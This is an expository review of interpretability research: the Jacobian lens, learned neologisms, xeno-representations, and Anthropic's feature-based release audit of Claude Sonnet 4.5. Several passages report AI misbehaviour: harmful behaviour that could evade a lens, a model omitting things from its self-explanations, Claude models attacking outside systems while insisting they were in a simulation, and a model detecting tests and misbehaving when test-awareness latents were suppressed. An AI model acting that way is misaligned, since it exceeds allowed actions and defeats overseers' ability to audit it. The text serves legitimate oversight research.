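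J-space accounts for at most 10% of activation variance. It is readable only from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end, and in the last few layers the lens mostly shows the next word. In a dictionary trained on the same model, at most about 15% of the latents line up with a few token directions and do more than promote the next word. The others seem to be mostly bookkeeping, such as a latent for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

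J-space matters more than one would expect from the 10% figure. For each unspoken middle step, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that implied it to get a direction for that step without using the lens. They then split the direction into a part inside J-space and a part outside. The inside part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the swap from changing the J-space part at later layers.

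They then suppressed J-space in general. At every token, over a band of middle layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active token directions. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed little. On a set of fourteen tasks, the results fell into two groups:

| Barely affected, even by the heaviest suppression | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unspoken middle step |
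| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Recalling trivia without options to choose from |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

The model's performance on maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

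The results in the left-hand column are a little less impressive than they look. The researchers left in any token among the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid deleting the answer. For a task like judging sentiment, the answer word may be most of what the model needs. They also removed only ten directions, while about 25 are usually active.

The more convincing evidence that the model can work without words comes from cases where two tasks use the same fact. Asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered García Márquez. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions, it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width with no number words visible in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared,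 and swapping them changed the reported length from 46 to 65. The model had tracked the length in both cases, but it put the length into J-space only when the task required reporting it or calculating with it.

If the lens shows nothing, an auditor should therefore not conclude that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about safety, and suggest that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through J-space.

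### A lens made of words finds what words can express

The lens has one direction per token, so it can show only concepts that a single token names. When a model recognises an attempt to plant hidden instructions in a web page, the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to combine them. Blackmail shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues give two partial remedies.

Their *template lens* starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the researchers average the model's activations just before the word would appear. They correct this average for how activations vary in general and use the result as the word's direction. The lens can read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but someone has to choose the list in advance, and the lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate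 steps.

Their *oracle lens* doesn't need a list, because a model proposes the short phrases itself. Another model turns each phrase into a direction, and a positive combination of those directions has to reconstruct the activation. The second model is frozen before the first starts its reinforcement learning, so the two can't develop a private code together, as the two halves of an NLA might. This makes the reconstruction worse. On Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with an NLA's.

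Both remedies add words and phrases to the list, so they still miss any concept that no phrase expresses. Suppose 100 tokens have perpendicular directions, and a concept points equally along all of them. Its cosine with each token is 0.1, and the best 25 tokens together capture only a quarter of its squared length. The lens would return a list of words in near-arbitrary order. If the concept pointed away from all 100, positive combinations of the tokens would capture none of it.

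Averaging over passages can also hide a concept that has no name. A named concept raises the chance of its name in many contexts, which is why "spider" shows up, but a nameless one can affect the output only through other words, and those may differ every time. If it makes "yes" more likely in half of all passages and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on "yes" is zero, although it influences every answer. Similarly, a Jacobian lens for AlphaZero would describe an activation by the chess moves it promotes. The concept behind the bishop move and the queen sacrifice required a different move in each puzzle, so averaged over thousands of positions it might not promote any particular move.

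This also limits what the 6% figure can support. The figure suggests that the part of a representation outside J-space contributes almost nothing to multi-step reasoning unless it works through J-space. But the middle steps in that experiment were concepts like China, each of which has a token for its name, so the experiment did not test whether a model can reason with nameless concepts outside J-space. Gurnee and colleagues allow that the model's true set of shared representations may be larger than the lens can find. They also suggest that words may have a privileged place in language models, since producing words is all that these models can do. That is plausible for a model trained mostly to continue human text, but less obviously true of one that has learned a great deal from tasks with checkable answers, where useful distinctions need not have names.

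At some tokens, the top words in the lens make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content that they failed to recognise. Some could well be nameless concepts, and an auditor could search for these by looking for lists that recur in passages with something in common. With the lens, readers can at least see that the output is hard to interpret, whereas an NLA would have written a fluent paragraph that hid the difficulty.

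## Inventing new words for machine concepts

Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens both describe a model's activity in existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper with a few small experiments, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines get wrong.

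### From different concepts to new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim begin by assuming that people and machines divide up the world differently. They draw two overlapping sets, one of human concepts and one of machine concepts. They suspect that AlphaGo's 37th move came from a pattern only the machine had. Even where the sets overlap, they expect that a model's notion of sentiment or of good code would differ from ours on close inspection.

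Interpretability may be a communication problem, because people have to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own to it. People invent words for unfamiliar things they often need to talk about, and the words that last are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and "thing" is so general that it tells a listener almost nothing. Descriptions of a network can fail in the same two ways. A complete list of its computations is exact but explains little, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is easy to understand but too vague to help anyone control the program.

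New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat", and they discourage readers from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one. For example, OpenAI once found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of text fairly well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. Labels that a model writes in ordinary words, such as "legal text about contracts", don't include this reminder.

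One of the objections they answer is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow, since today's models already share far more of our concepts than earlier ones did. They reply that people will never be able to reason about adversarial examples (tiny changes to an input that drastically change the response), and that machines which outperform people will widen the gap. The second reply assumes that outperforming people requires new concepts, which may not be true. But the objection is flawed too, because a model could acquire every human concept and still add its own.

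Another objection is that we don't need new words, because a longer description can always replace a missing one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, and argue only that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. That is a much weaker claim than their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". If every machine concept has an English description, we could understand AI with our existing vocabulary, though slowly.

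One argument for inventing new words rather than mapping every circuit of a network is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

### How a new word is trained

The method adds one token $w$ to the model's vocabulary. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, the *embedding*, for each token it reads. Training changes only the new token's embedding $E_w$, which starts as a copy of an existing word's embedding. In Mistral 7B, a model that a later study used, training adjusts 4,096 numbers, compared with 3.4 million for a common lightweight form of fine-tuning. The model processes prompts without the new word exactly as it did before.

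The word acquires its meaning from examples. Each has a prompt $x$ containing the word, a chosen answer $y_c$ that shows the concept, and a rejected answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Training adjusts $E_w$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_0(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)}\right).$$

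Here $p$ and $p_0$ are the model's probabilities with the current and starting embeddings, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta = 0.2$. (The published equation has a plus sign before the starting ratio, but the loss that the paper's text describes needs a minus.) The left-hand term rewards the word for making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the right-hand term rewards it for making the chosen answer more likely outright.

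Both terms are necessary. Suppose one embedding raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 3 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 2, while another lowers the chosen answer's by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10. The left-hand term is 0.31 for both embeddings. The right-hand term is 0.44 for the useful embedding and 1.31 for the one that makes both answers less likely. Early runs without the right-hand term reduced the probability of both good and bad answers, and the model's text became incoherent.

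### Teaching Gemma length, variety and its own taste

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on a small Google model, Gemma 2B. For the length experiment, they took 700 instructions from LIMA, a public collection of varied requests, and added "Ensure that the response is" followed by a range of either 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, with the new word in place of "Ensure". A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote its answers until they fit the range. These became the chosen answers, and Gemini's first attempts became the rejected ones.

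When asked in ordinary English, Gemma never met either length range on the test instructions. For example, its tiramisu recipe was hundreds of words short of the requested 600 to 1,000. With the new word, many more answers fell within the requested range. The range was still written in plain English, so the new word worked in combination with the rest of the sentence.

For the diversity experiment, Gemini wrote up to five different answers to each instruction, seeing its earlier answers each time. In the training data, the latest answer was the chosen one and the answer before it was the rejected one. The test was to guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time and within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses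 much more varied, although the training data didn't involve guessing numbers.

The researchers could already describe length and variety in English. They made one attempt to learn a concept from the model, namely what Gemma considers a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers used the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers to train a new word, "good" with a subscript M. When then asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it rated 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" answers.

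Gemma refused the "not good" version of the tiramisu request, saying that recipes with hazardous ingredients are unsafe. This is informative because refusals were often among the answers Gemma rated lowest. But those ratings came from an English prompt asking how good each answer was, so the concept was already close to one that people have. A difference of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without the score for the ordinary word "good".

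### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, then asked the model to explain them, for example by giving synonyms. They call the replies *self-verbalizations*. The model had never seen a description of any of the words, only answers that showed the concept. For the word trained on incorrect answers, one reply described answers that lack coherence and are "like a digital shrug".

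The model could easily invent such a reply, so the researchers devised *plug-in evaluation*, which puts the explanation into the prompt in place of the word and measures how far it produces the same behaviour. In the table, 0% is Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples. For the long explanations, the researchers asked twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one instruction.

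| Word trained to produce | Learned word | Long explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

I doubt that the model's understanding of its own words explains most of the 83% average for the long explanations. Every question included the request "Give me a ... answer" with the new word in it, so Gemma's replies demonstrated the behaviour while describing it. When asked what answers to prompts with the flattery word are like, Gemma called them almost robotic and overly formal, but it complimented the user in other replies. Gemini's summary told the model to open with a warm compliment, an instruction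 Gemini can only have got from those compliments. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the same for "like". A useful control would give Gemini a few ordinary answers that Gemma wrote when prompted with the word, without any self-description, and ask it to describe them.

Plug-in evaluation can also give a high score to an explanation that describes something other than the training examples. For the wrong-answer concept, those examples were factually incorrect answers, but Gemini's summary was a request for random words or strings of characters. It scored 127%, presumably because the judge counts gibberish as wrong.

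The single-word synonyms given for a new word often seem to reflect the embedding that the new word started from. The "like" and wrong-answer words both started as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the "like" word, and "small", "tiny" and "little" for the wrong-answer word. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

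### The "lack" answer

The best-known result of this work came from an early experiment in which Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. The researchers thought this was plainly wrong but tried it anyway. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4.

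Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that seem unrelated to people but have the same effect on the model. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that "lack" matches the learned word's terse tone better than explicitly asking for a single sentence does.

Gemma described the new token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", an invented meaning, and "lack" was second in its list of synonyms. Asking for "a record answer" left the length at 42.8 sentences, but "a text answer" cut it to 17.7, almost as much as "lack" did. It is also unclear whether the synonym works only on machines. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out, which would be easy to test on a few dozen people.

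If machine-only synonyms are common, they are a problem for anyone reading a model's explanations, because an English word might have a meaning for the model that readers wouldn't suspect, and the explanation would still pass plug-in evaluation.

A learned word adds little when English already has a good one. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained words for short answers and for answers aimed at children. For short answers, the learned word closed 95.5% of the gap and plain instructions closed 94.8%. For children's answers, plain instructions did better, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the learned word. When asked about the children's word, the model sometimes produced made-up words such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to output the new token,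 which the model had never learned to produce, so they may not be names for the model's own concepts.

### What the harder direction would need

To teach people a machine concept, researchers first need examples of it. Gemini could write long answers on request, but nobody can request examples of a concept that has no name, so researchers have to sort answers using something in the model itself. The obvious approach is to compare a strong model's answers with a weak one's. The follow-up did something close to this with a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave examples instead.

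But pairs like these differ in many ways, and the trained word may capture whichever difference is easiest to learn. About 63% of the "more probable" answers were also short. When the researchers asked for answers that were more probable and also contained numbers, only 4% were short and the success rate fell to 24%, though numbers may themselves make an answer less probable. Researchers might get cleaner pairs by generating answers with and without steering on one of the crosscoder latents whose labels failed, then training a word on the difference.

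The new word should also be an embedding in the model under study. An embedding is only an input to a frozen network, so it can activate what the network already computes but can't add a concept it lacks. A small model's word for a large model's concept would capture only the part the small model can represent.

Word counts and judges can score only concepts that have names, so the explanation has to be checked another way. The training loss suggests a substitute. Suppose that on new pairs, the word raises the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 5, and an English explanation in its place raises them by 3. The explanation then accounts for 60% of the word's effect and misses the remaining 40%. Such a gap is plausible. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tied reckless sports and finance advice to a learned word, and after they removed the word,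 21 typed prompts barely brought the advice back.

An auditor would want this check anyway, since the model under audit writes the explanation and may have reasons to leave things out. The learned word doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But as "lack" shows, an explanation can work on a model without teaching a reader anything. People would therefore have to be tested too, by sorting new pairs into chosen and rejected, much as the grandmasters solved new puzzles. Hewitt also concedes that nobody yet knows when models can explain learned words, and asks whether they do worse when a concept depends less on particular words. Most concepts that people lack probably depend less on particular words.

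### Which gap a new word closes

A new word helps most when people lack a word for a concept. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They still have to learn the concept from examples, which is harder than naming it.

A learned word can represent a concept for which a dictionary has no latent, and it doesn't require a dictionary. But training a word doesn't search for concepts, so someone must first notice a difference and collect pairs of examples that show it.

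Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect successful new words to name concepts a little beyond people's current understanding, borrowing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can't take in anything further away. A word for a more distant concept could still be useful for control. Gemma handled "not good" without any training on the negative, so an overseer could ask a model for answers that are *not* $w$ without knowing what $w$ means. But the overseer couldn't tell whether the request still ruled out the right thing in situations unlike the training examples.

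## A proposal to study representations that no human concept fits

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim hoped that new words would name machine concepts slightly beyond what people now understand. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a language model may represent and use distinctions that no human concept adequately fits, so a new word could refer to such a distinction without conveying what it is.

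The proposal distinguishes its claim, that some representations fit no human concept, from the usual reasons for calling AI alien. A model could outperform people, pursue goals nobody wanted, or propose research that no scientist was likely to think of, and people might still understand all of it once somebody explained it.

### What the model represents and what people can interpret

Let $M$ be all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let $H$ be the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The remainder is

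$$X = M \setminus H,$$

and Pierucci and colleagues call its members *xeno-representations*. Human concepts that the model lacks fall outside both sets.

The contents of $X$ depend on what "available" means. If it covers only the concepts people have today, $X$ includes every concept that merely lacks a word, and AlphaZero's chess ideas belonged to it until a grandmaster learned them. If it covers every concept people could ever form, $X$ contains only what is beyond human grasp. Pierucci and colleagues suggest both readings. They hope people will eventually understand some xeno-representations, but they also write that even complete access to a model's internal state might reveal no equivalent human concept.

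*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines *alien concepts* more clearly, as machine concepts that are effectively untranslatable, excluding those that people could learn with effort or good explanations. It also states the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no alien concepts vital to their behaviour. Interpretability researchers more or less have to assume this, since it is unclear how they could proceed otherwise, but that is not evidence that it is true.

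Pierucci and colleagues also give examples of xeno-representations, all hypothetical. The most remote, the "xenofold", is spread over many layers, and researchers could recognise it only by how its parts relate and what they cause. The mildest, the "Echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They say human terms can describe the Echoid completely, which by their own definition puts it in $H$.

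### The counting argument

In the formal case for $X$, a state is the activation at one layer. A property is any set of states, such as those whose component along the refusal direction exceeds some threshold. A description is a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics or code. There are only countably many descriptions, because you can list the strings of length one, then length two, and so on.

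If there are infinitely many states, no list $P_1, P_2, \dots$ can include every property. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be different states, and let $Q$ be a property that contains $z_n$ exactly when $P_n$ does not. Then $Q$ differs from each $P_n$ at $z_n$, so it is not on the list. Since all finite descriptions can be put in a list, some properties have no finite description.

This is true, but it holds for any system with infinitely many states. Schwarz's *On the cardinality of worlds* gives the example of a dart that could land on any point of a continuous dartboard. English has too few expressions to name every point, but it can describe any landing point as precisely as a player could need, so we don't conclude that darts involves concepts humans can't grasp.

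Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With $N$ states there are $2^N$ properties, and a list giving a yes or no for each state can describe any of them. For example, three yes-or-no numbers have 8 states and 256 properties, each described by eight answers. For an activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, the list would need $2^{65{,}536}$ answers. Nearly all of its properties have no description short enough to write down, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is about the length of descriptions.

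They also grant that most of these properties are arbitrary sets that the network never uses, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people cannot describe. But the argument is weaker still, because the network's weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes. For example, the phrase "the states from which the remaining layers would answer 'yes'", together with the weights, specifies that set exactly. Every distinction that the network computes therefore has a finite description, and the counting argument doesn't supply any member of $X$.

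The important question is whether the distinctions a network uses have short descriptions in terms people can follow, since a file of eight billion weights doesn't help anyone understand them. Counting sets cannot settle this question.

### Do researchers find only what they search for?

Pierucci and colleagues also ask why interpretability studies keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth when networks could represent information in a vast number of ways. They compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any aliens. They attribute the pattern to the search methods, which would return familiar concepts whatever else a model contained. A probe needs examples that somebody has already labelled. Network Dissection, an older method for image models, compares a network's units with a fixed list of visual concepts. The persona-vector method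 starts from an English description of a character trait.

SAEs are the obvious counterexample, since their training involves no human concepts. Even their surprising latents, such as the base64 ones, have mostly been easy to understand. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers usually judge even these methods by whether the results get coherent labels, as Jiralerspong and Bricken partly did with their crosscoder latents.

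Label tests reject many latents, from 17% in the crosscoders to about 90% in SharedSAE's stricter test. Almost all the published examples come from latents that passed.

The SAE evidence makes it unlikely that no human concept fits most of the common features in today's language models. It is much weaker evidence about rare features, because SAE training allocates latents to the features that occur most often. If a few xeno-representations existed, search bias would therefore explain why nobody had noticed them, but it gives no reason to think they exist.

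Pierucci and colleagues draw their positive evidence from models trained on signals other than human language. One such model, TweetyBERT, learned notes, syllables and phrases from unlabeled recordings of canary song. They cite this to show that researchers can find stable structure before anyone translates it. But people already use these categories, so here too an unsupervised method returned familiar ones. Electronic noses are more promising because their gas sensors divide up smells differently from a human nose, though a chemist could perhaps still describe the divisions in terms of molecules.

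Agents trained to cooperate may be a better place to look, because human text has less influence on their training than on ordinary language modelling. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues, whose agents developed codes that were nearly perfect for their task but that people could hardly interpret, and by Lee, Cho and Kiela, whose agents began with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a non-linguistic task. These results show only that the pressure towards human categories can weaken, since an unreadable code can still express ordinary concepts, as a cipher does.

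### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

The most useful part of the proposal separates two kinds of knowledge. *Designation* means being able to say which internal structure is under study, by giving its coordinates, an identifier or a procedure that finds it. *Interpretation* means being able to say what distinction the structure encodes. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens go straight for words, whereas Pierucci and colleagues would postpone the words and study the structure first. A candidate xeno-representation should meet three conditions:

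- **Reproducible:** researchers can find the same structure again across prompts and datasets, preferably with independent methods.
- **Causal:** changing it changes the model's output in a specific way, and matched controls, such as random directions of the same size, do not have the same effect.
- **Resistant to labelling:** attempts to describe it give weak or shifting accounts while the structure itself stays the same.

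Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* why the causal condition is necessary. They trained small models on artificial languages whose grammar they had written, then trained SAEs on the models' activations. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, in which a valid string can end only when every operator has its operands. One latent was active exactly when a string needed one more expression.

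If the model used that latent, forcing it on or off should have made strings end too early or too late. Menon and colleagues clamped it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum, and at every setting the model added exactly the four, one, two and eight expressions that the unfinished strings needed. Clamping a latent for adjectives in a simple fragment of English also had essentially no visible effect on the output, though both latents had clear labels that fitted the input.

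These results also suggest that researchers who discard a candidate after one failed intervention could be discarding a sign of something the model uses. The models wrote valid strings more than 99% of the time, so the arithmetic model almost certainly kept a count somewhere. The latent reflected that count but was not the part that later layers read.

Reproducibility depends on the training settings too. For the arithmetic language, Menon and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions from a TopK sparse autoencoder. On average, the model still wrote valid strings 99.9% of the time without normalisation, but never did when the autoencoder normalised both its input and its reconstruction.

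### A candidate that passes

Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that is active on a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music (one that seems about to end a phrase and then doesn't), an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Expectation violation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might group them by something more exact. Suppose researchers find such a latent in a language model and apply the test to it. The numbers here are invented.

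Five dictionaries trained with different random seeds each contain a latent in nearly the same direction that is active on the same passages, so the candidate is reproducible.

While exploring, they notice that strengthening the latent makes the model go back and qualify something it wrote earlier. They fix this as the outcome to measure and move to new prompts. The model qualifies an earlier statement in 60 of 200 answers when they steer with the candidate, and in 24 of 200 when they steer with random directions of the same length. Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarising such results with a Bayes factor,

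$$\text{BF}_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)},$$

which measures how much more probable the data $D$ are if the candidate has an effect of its own ($H_1$) than if it acts like any other disturbance ($H_0$). If all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor here is about 2,000.

The new prompts are essential because a large search can produce high Bayes factors by chance. A candidate with no effect of its own has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 2,000. A team that checks 1,000 latents against 50 possible outcomes makes 50,000 comparisons, so it could expect up to 25 such results from latents with no effect of their own.

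Finally, the researchers label the latent several times, each time from different snippets. The labels include "legal exceptions", "music theory" and "reversals in a story". None predicts the latent's activity on new text much better than chance, so the candidate has met all three conditions.

An ordinary explanation could produce all of this. Suppose the model has a feature $u$ for a later statement overriding an earlier one, and a separate feature $w$ for technical writing about rules, with perpendicular directions of length 1. They often occur together, so the SAE saves a latent by merging them into one with the direction

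$$d = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Either feature alone activates this latent at 0.71 times its own strength, so the latent is active on a broken promise, which involves $u$, and on a page of harmony rules, which involves $w$. Different labelling runs describe one or the other, and neither description predicts all of the latent's activity. Steering along $d$ adds a good deal of $u$, which makes the model revise its statements. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $u$, so the controls don't reproduce the effect. The five dictionaries agree because all were trained on text in which the two features occur together.

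Feature absorption could also produce a false positive in the test. Suppose a latent fires on words that start with S, except for the many that have latents of their own. It would be stable and could influence spelling, but its exceptions would look arbitrary to anyone trying to label it.

Researchers can look for such causes by training dictionaries of other sizes on different text, or by steering with $u$ and $w$ separately, though they would first have to think of $u$ and $w$ as candidates. They could also teach people to sort new passages by the concept. If people succeeded, that would show that the concept lacked only a word. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, so the labelling condition depends as much on the labellers' skill as on how strange the model is.

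The approach could still be useful to an auditor. A latent that reliably changes how a model uses its tools is worth monitoring or suppressing even if no one can name it. But the auditor has to choose an outcome to measure, and can only choose one that people know how to describe.

### Could a concept be untranslatable?

Philosophers have long disputed whether the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that it does not. He rejected the view that cultures or scientific eras may have different *conceptual schemes*, systems of categories so unlike each other that nobody can translate between them.

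Davidson associates a conceptual scheme with a language, so a completely different scheme would be a language we could not translate at all. He asks what would make it a language. One answer is that it organises the world or our experience. But you can organise only a collection of things, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet, and anyone who picks out the same things already shares many of our concepts. Another answer is that it fits all the possible evidence, which for Davidson amounts to being true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable.

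He replies that we don't understand truth independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence $s$ in it, a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p,$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into our own language. For an untranslatable sentence, there is no $p$ to write down.

Davidson also considers partial failures of translation. If a friend calls a ketch a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend either has misjudged the boat or uses the word differently. You can choose between these explanations only because you agree about most other things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

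Most of this argument does not apply to Pierucci and colleagues, whose claim is about gaps in a model that otherwise shares many of our concepts. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple terms with no match in another, and says that we can make sense of such local failures against a background of successful translation. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) goes further, using Davidson's own work to argue that he equivocates in inferring from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes.

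His argument is more of a problem for the word "representation". Pierucci and colleagues say that a structure represents a distinction if it systematically tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. Steering can show that a structure takes part in the computation. But to show that it tracks a regularity, researchers need to say something about which regularity, and then they have started to interpret it. Otherwise they have found a structure that affects the computation but whose content is unknown, and it might not represent anything.

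Davidson also imagines two languages: Saturnian, which can be translated into English, and Plutonian, which can be translated into Saturnian but not into English. He asks how we could know that a Saturnian speaker was really translating Plutonian. Anyone who hopes that a chain of AI models will explain the strongest one to us has to answer the same question about each link.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) reconstructs the exchange. Nagel took Davidson's position to imply that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He argued that people whose mental age stays at nine for life will never conceive of some things that we can, and that beings with far better minds might likewise conceive of things that we never will. Edward finds this intuitive but objects that it leaves Davidson's argument from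 Tarski unanswered.

In Edward's own example, a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign, and the players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move", but the child can't follow it, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow explanations this complicated. Every truth could therefore be translatable into our language even if we could never understand some of them, and Davidson could accept this.

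The child is in a similar position to someone reading a network's weights. The weights specify everything the network computes in terms of multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, but no one can follow the whole computation. If some model concepts are beyond human grasp, it is more plausibly because their explanations are too long to follow than because no language could express them. In that case people have more hope of understanding than the child does, because they can use computers and better notation to follow longer explanations.

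### Candidates so far

Pierucci and colleagues report no actual xeno-representation, but they discuss a real incident in which Claude models attacked outside systems during misconfigured security tests, after the testers had told them the environment was a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

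Pierucci and colleagues take the incident to show how hard it is to find the internal variables behind an action, and they say it is not evidence of a xeno-representation. That seems right, since Anthropic attributed a similar conclusion by another of the models to biased reasoning that let it continue its task, and people also reason this way.

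## Release audits that read a model through labelled features

Developers already use labelled features to help judge whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic describes this work in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with each Claude model. Nobody has yet found a concept that no human idea fits, but an overlooked latent could affect a release decision.

### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

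Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The researchers wanted to know what post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had changed inside the model.

They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with more than a million latents on the middle layer of one snapshot from this phase, so the dictionary was new and specific to this model. They ran it on an early snapshot and the final model, then ranked the latents by how much their average strength per token had risen on each of several sets of prompts. An unnamed language model wrote most of the labels, and people rewrote a few of them.

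Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. On all four, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" was among the five that rose most. Other latents that rose had labels about fictional content, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety". None of these labels refers to a test. The researchers inferred that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as staged, partly because it wrote this more often as training went on. Without those remarks, an auditor could easily have thought the "fake or suspicious content" latent was about fraud, a word it makes the model more likely to write.

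The researchers then weakened 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the latents from the ranking, and six were latents they found by other means, such as checking which were active where the model wrote about being tested. The last four were differences between the activations on two paired prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

In 100 scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved, and it called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time. Weakening any of the directions made it do so less often. Weakening some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Weakening ten random latents by the same amount caused no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just general damage to the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

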